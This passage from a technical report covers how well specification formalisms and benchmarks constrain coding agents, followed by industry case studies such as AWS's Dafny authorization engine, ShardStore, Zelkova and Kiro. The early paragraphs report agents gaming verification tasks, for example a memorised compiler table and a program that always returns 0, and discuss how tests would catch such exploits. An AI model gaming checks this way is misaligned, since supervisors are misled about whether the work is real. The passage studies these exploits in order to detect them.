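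In five other cases, agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct. Ye and colleagues consider this legitimate because the programs were correct, but the programs were less efficient. The specifications did not mention speed. A supervisor who cares about speed has to ask for it, because otherwise an agent that has to prove its work will have good reason to choose a slower program that is easier to prove correct.

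The benchmark also lets agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet, if they believe it is, instead of cheating. During development, such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

### Agents and the other formalisms

None of these experiments requires an agent to satisfy a property-based test or a refinement type, and none gives an agent the same task under different formalisms. Biyani and Dvijotham list property testing as one way to show that a task is faulty but do not evaluate it.

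Property-based tests would probably catch some of the exploits. The memorised compiler works only on the programs in its table, so a test that generated new C programs and compared the results with a trusted compiler's would expose it almost immediately. Generating queries that each combined several features would also have caught the faulty database. But the program that always returns 0 would pass any number of random tests if the property required only a non-negative result.

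For formal contracts, the closest figures to SpecBench's gap come from running hidden tests on programs that had passed a verifier. In experiments by Vempaty and colleagues, 11% and 15% of fully verified Rust solutions failed such tests. Ma and colleagues also had their model repair real Python projects. For each repair, it had to submit a change to the project and a separate, formally verified program that captured the required behaviour. After training, 88.1% of the verified programs passed, but only 72.5% of the changes passed the project's hidden tests. The verifier did not check the change itself, so a model could prove the right behaviour and still fail to implement it in the project.

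These differences are smaller than many of the gaps in SpecBench, but this does not show that agents find contracts harder to exploit than tests, because the tasks also differ. The Rust solutions were mostly short and the Python repairs started from working projects, while SpecBench tasks require building whole systems from scratch.

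## Where each formalism is used in industry

Programmers used all four formalisms long before coding agents existed. Some companies have published accounts of who wrote and read the specifications and how much work they took. Most of the detailed accounts come from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

### Property-based tests

Hypothesis has at least 200,000 downloads a day, according to de Oliveira and colleagues. Build systems download packages automatically, so this is a poor guide to how many people write properties. In a 2024 survey of more than 30,000 Python developers by the toolmaker JetBrains, 4% mentioned Hypothesis, compared with 53% for pytest, the most popular testing framework. Hypothesis tests usually run inside pytest, so the two overlap, but the survey suggests that most people who test Python code write only ordinary tests.

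Hypothesis users include the developers of NumPy, PyTorch (a machine learning library) and Polars (a library for data tables). De Oliveira and colleagues found 7,612 property-based tests in 244 public projects, about 31 per project. Generating inputs is the main difficulty, as at Jane Street, and accounts for 37% of the 213 forum questions they studied. Hypothesis includes a tool, Ghostwriter, that fills in templates for common properties. It could fully produce only 18% of 203 developer-written tests, even though all 203 were of kinds it supports.

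AWS added property-based testing to its coding tool Kiro when the tool became generally available, *AWS Extends Kiro AI Tool to Generate Higher Quality Code* reports. The user describes a feature, and Kiro writes requirements in fixed sentence patterns, such as a requirement that when a user adds a car to their favourites, the system shall show it in their list. Kiro then derives properties from the requirements and tests them on many random combinations of users and cars. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* explains that each property links back to its requirement, so the user can compare the two without reading test code.

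Kiro's property-based tests are optional by default, and the documentation warns that a property that is too weak will pass even when the behaviour is wrong. When a test fails, the user can have Kiro change the code, the test or the requirement, and choosing the wrong one can hide a real fault.

Another Kiro feature looks for mistakes in the requirements themselves. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* gives the example of a property-management platform that must "remove the record" when an owner confirms a deletion. This could mean erasing the record or only hiding it from users. The tool finds such ambiguities as follows:

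1. A language model translates the requirement into logic several times.
2. A solver groups the translations that are logically equivalent.
3. If nearly all the translations fall into one group, the tool adopts that reading. If they are widely scattered, it discards them, and the requirement needs rewording.
4. If a few groups dominate, the solver finds a situation in which the two largest disagree, and the tool asks the user which reading they meant.

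Kiro measures the scatter as entropy. The usual formula is

> H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of translations in group i. If six of ten translations erase the record and four hide it, H is about 0.97. If all ten agree, it is 0, and if all ten differ, it is about 3.3.

This is close to TiCoder's method applied to requirements instead of programs, and the user never sees the logic. It has the same weakness, since ten identical misreadings give an entropy of 0 and the user then gets no questions. Users can also let a language model answer the questions, in which case no person validates the requirement. Kiro's pages describe the company's own product, so they are better evidence of what the tool does than of how well it works.

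### Contracts

Contracts are hard to count because an ordinary `assert` can serve as one. In 2014, Estler and colleagues studied 21 projects in Eiffel, C# and Java that already used contracts. In most of them, more than a third of the program elements, such as functions and classes, had contracts. Because of how the projects were chosen, these results cannot be used to estimate how many programmers use contracts.

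C++26, the 2026 version of the C++ standard, added the language's first built-in contracts, which let programmers attach preconditions and postconditions to a function. Compiler settings determine whether the finished program checks or ignores them, so a supervisor would need to ask which setting the live system uses, as with Python's `-O` option.

Normally the developer of a function writes its contract, and the developers who call the function read it. Language models can also write contracts. Lahiri reports that, in a research test, postconditions from language models caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of past faults from large Java projects. Some of these bugs had been missed by an older tool that infers conditions from program runs.

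### Refinement types and Microsoft's parsers

Few companies report using refinement types. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025), a survey of the company's methods, covers model checkers, provers and several kinds of testing, but no tool whose main purpose is refinement types. The reasons probably include the difficulties that LiquidHaskell users described and the fact that LiquidHaskell works only with Haskell, which relatively few companies use.

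Refinement types are more common as part of other tools than on their own. The language F* combines them with proofs of properties that a solver cannot decide alone. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* notes that Firefox and the Linux kernel include code from EverCrypt, a cryptography library that specialists wrote and proved correct in F*. The project the paper describes, written in Dafny, uses a type for whole numbers from 0 to 2,147,483,647, the non-negative numbers that fit into a Java `int`.

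Microsoft has gone further in hiding the proofs. A parser splits an incoming message into its fields, and attackers often send malformed messages to exploit mistakes in parsers. Microsoft's EverParse generates parsers from descriptions in a small language called 3D, along with a proof that each parser never reads outside the message and accepts only messages that fit the description. Microsoft uses these parsers in Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines.

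A 3D description lists a message's fields and can attach a condition to each, much like a refinement type. For example, a message in the internet protocol UDP starts with an 8-byte header that includes the message's total length, so that length must be at least 8. The engineer writes that condition, and EverParse produces the code and the proof. If the engineer forgets the condition, EverParse still produces a verified parser, but it accepts a message with a stated length of 3.

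3DGen, a research system that Lahiri helped build, uses AI agents to write the 3D description from the prose of a published network standard. A tool generates test messages from each draft, and the agents use the results to improve it. The system has produced verified parsers for 20 standard formats. As with Philipp's SSH component, a reviewer can compare the description with a published standard, but few requests to a coding agent come with one.

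### Amazon's authorization engine

The AWS authorization engine decides whether to allow each request by checking it against the customer's policies. More than 200 services use the engine, which runs over a billion times a second. Chakarov and colleagues spent four years replacing the old Java engine with one that they wrote and proved in Dafny. The new engine went live in 2024 without incident and is about three times as fast.

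The top level of the specification is easy to read. The engine allows a request only if at least one policy allows it and none forbids it. The definitions underneath are more difficult, such as the one for when a file name matches a pattern with wildcards.

Dafny specialists worked out the specification from the old code and its documentation. They proved 52 general statements about it, for example that a policy forbidding a request always overrides one allowing it. The engineers who ran the old engine did not know Dafny, so the team built a compiler that produced Java those engineers could review.

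The 2,751 lines of Dafny implementation code needed 11,570 lines of specification and proofs, plus 1,557 lines describing the Java libraries. Specifying, coding and proving took only a third of the total effort. Another third went into the compiler, and the rest into testing and validation.

The proofs were also hard to maintain. Most changes to the code or tools broke at least one proof, which delayed releases by up to 14 days. Rewriting the fragile proofs helped, but the proofs for the text-handling code grew from 300 lines to 1,100.

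The team tested the specification as thoroughly as other teams test code. Early on, random tests exposed 13 differences between the specification and the old engine. Later, the team ran both engines side by side on live requests and found seven more. All seven came from inaccuracies or omissions in the specification, rather than faults in the tools or the proofs.

One of the seven arose because the team had left milliseconds out of dates and times to make the proofs easier. If a permission expires 0.5 seconds after noon and a request arrives 0.2 seconds later, the request is too late, but without milliseconds both times are noon. The last version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests before the launch.

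For Cedar, a newer language for access policies, AWS chose a less laborious method. Engineers proved properties of a simple model, first in Dafny and later in Lean. They wrote the production code by hand in Rust and compare its outputs with the model's on random inputs. *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023) reports dozens of bugs, some in the model and some in the code. As Chakarov and colleagues note, this method gives less assurance that the production code matches its specification, because engineers test the match rather than prove it.

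### Simple models of a storage node

S3 is AWS's file storage service. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how AWS checked ShardStore, a program that writes S3 customers' data to disk. ShardStore had about 44,000 lines of Rust and changed often, so the team considered a full proof impractical.

ShardStore's engineers wrote a model of each component, which is a much simpler program with the same intended behaviour. For example, ShardStore's index uses a complicated structure on disk, while its model is an ordinary table in memory. Stateful property-based tests compare each component with its model. The model also defines which recent changes ShardStore may lose in a crash. Other tools check for errors in concurrent code by running the program's steps in many different orders.

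The approach stopped 16 faults from reaching production, including several that could have lost data. Two of the 16 were in the models. The tests missed one fault in how the program handled missing cache entries, because every test used a cache so large that entries were almost never missing. A colleague found the fault in code review, and the tests found it too once the team made the cache smaller.

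Two experts in formal methods worked on this full-time for nine months, and a third joined for three. The ShardStore engineers then took over most of it, although none of them had used formal methods before. By the time of the paper, they had been the last to edit 18% of the lines in the test code, and four had written new checks for concurrent code.

Writing the models in Rust helped. The experts first used Alloy and similar notations, but switched to Rust after talking with the engineers who would maintain the models. The engineers can also use the models in place of real components in ordinary tests, which gives them another reason to keep the models up to date.

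The two AWS projects show how much more a proof can cost than a check against a model:

| | Authorization engine (proved) | ShardStore (checked against models) |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does the work | 2,751 lines | 44,048 lines |
| Specifications, proofs and checks | 13,127 lines | 8,872 lines |
| Lines of checking per 100 lines of code | 477 | 20 |

The comparison is rough because the languages and programs differ. But only 450 lines of ShardStore's checking code are models, the part that defines correct behaviour, and an engineer could read them in an afternoon.

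### TLA+ and P for designs

AWS engineers have used TLA+ since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. TLA+ helped them find subtle design faults before writing any code. But as more teams tried it, many engineers struggled to learn it. Brooker and Desai attribute this to the fact that TLA+ looks more like mathematics than ordinary code.

AWS has invested in P, a language in which engineers describe a system as a set of components that exchange messages and change state in response. Most engineers there already think about their systems this way. The people who design a system write its P model, and a checker looks for sequences of events that break the requirements. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that anyone who reads a file immediately after an update gets the new version, and the checker exposed several design faults early.

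AWS built PObserve in 2023 to connect these models to the code. It checks conformance by comparing the logs of a running system with its P model.

The reported benefits include speed as well as correctness. While modelling how the Aurora database confirms a change across several machines, engineers saw they could safely cut network round trips from 2 to 1.5. Brooker and Desai say such improvements are common, because engineers make bolder changes when they can check them.

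### Fixed questions about access policies

AWS customers write policies that define who may use their data, and a mistake can expose private files to the internet. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano et al.) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates these policies into logic and checks them with a solver. Specialists defined the translation and the checks once, so customers supply only the policy, which they had to write anyway.

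According to *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024), AWS wanted a definition of "public" for access policies that needs no further information from the customer, so that protection takes a single click. The definition treats the particular accounts, users and networks named in a policy as trusted. A policy makes data public if it lets in anyone else.

Here is a simplified version of a policy from *Access Control Verification for Everyone* (2020), with a shortened account number. One rule allows account 1111 to read the files in a folder called `my-bucket`. A second rule forbids all use of those files except from the private network `vpc-abc`. The check works like this:

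1. The tool writes down when the policy allows a request:

```text
allowed = (account = 1111 and action = read and file in my-bucket)
          and not (file in my-bucket and network ≠ vpc-abc)
```

2. It lists the trusted parties, which are account 1111 and network `vpc-abc`.
3. It asks the solver for a request that the policy allows even though it comes from another account and another network.
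4. The solver finds none, because the first line of the formula requires account 1111. The policy is not public.

If someone changes the first rule to allow every account, written as an asterisk in AWS's notation, the policy is still not public because the second rule blocks every request from outside `vpc-abc`. A tool that only searched for asterisks would raise a false alarm. If someone then deletes the second rule, the solver can find a counterexample, such as account 9999 reading a file from a home internet connection.

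The answer covers only this question, so if a policy names a former supplier's account, the check counts that account as trusted under its definition and reports no problem. AWS's Access Analyzer helps by listing who has access and letting the customer say which access they intended. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes this as the reverse of the usual process, in which users first specify what they want. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* explains how the tool condenses a complicated policy into a few statements that a customer can review. The customer still has to recognise the supplier's account as a mistake, which requires knowledge of the business but not of logic.

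The approach works because every customer uses the same policy language and has similar concerns, so AWS can reuse the specialists' work for all of them. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni et al., 2025) extends the analysis to several types of policy that affect one another, because a single policy may not determine the final decision.

A company that needs to prove an unusual property has to hire or train its own specialists. Stedi, which sells software for exchanging business data, needed to prove that its staff could never read customers' data. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes the checker Stedi built for this.

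### What adoption says about merit

How widely a formalism is used depends on the effort it takes, habits and tools as well as its merit. Four years of work made sense for an engine that runs a billion times a second, but not for a small company's booking system. Most published figures on effort also predate AI models that can write long proofs. If an agent can now write most of a project's 11,570 lines of specification and proof, Dafny's past rarity is weak evidence against using it with agents. Agents would save less of the effort needed to validate the specification.

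Habit also has a large influence on which formalisms industry uses. Brooker and Desai note that universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning and many developers are still unfamiliar with property-based testing. They also describe many formal tools as academic and hard to use. An agent that can already use the tools removes some of these obstacles.

The reported benefits are probably larger than a fair sample would show. Companies have little reason to publish accounts of abandoned proofs, and most of these papers come from people who worked on the projects they describe. The reports also lack control groups. ShardStore's checks stopped 16 faults, but nobody knows how many of them more ordinary testing would have caught.

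In two cases, engineers who had tried a well-established formalism moved towards a notation closer to everyday programming. AWS moved towards P because many engineers found TLA+ hard, and the ShardStore experts replaced Alloy with Rust. These choices are good evidence about what programmers will maintain, but much weaker evidence about people who cannot program, who would find a model in Rust as unreadable as one in Alloy.

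Hardly any of these deployments put non-experts in charge of the specification. Access Analyzer comes closest, but many of its users are administrators who already write policies. Having an AI model write the specification does not make up for the missing expertise. At the seminar that Chechik and colleagues organised, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin presented preliminary results from a study in which people and AI agents turned the same informal goals for search-and-rescue drones into precise designs. The agents' documents, which Castillo-Effen called "specifictions", were well formed, but the agents often settled details too early and then built on their mistakes.
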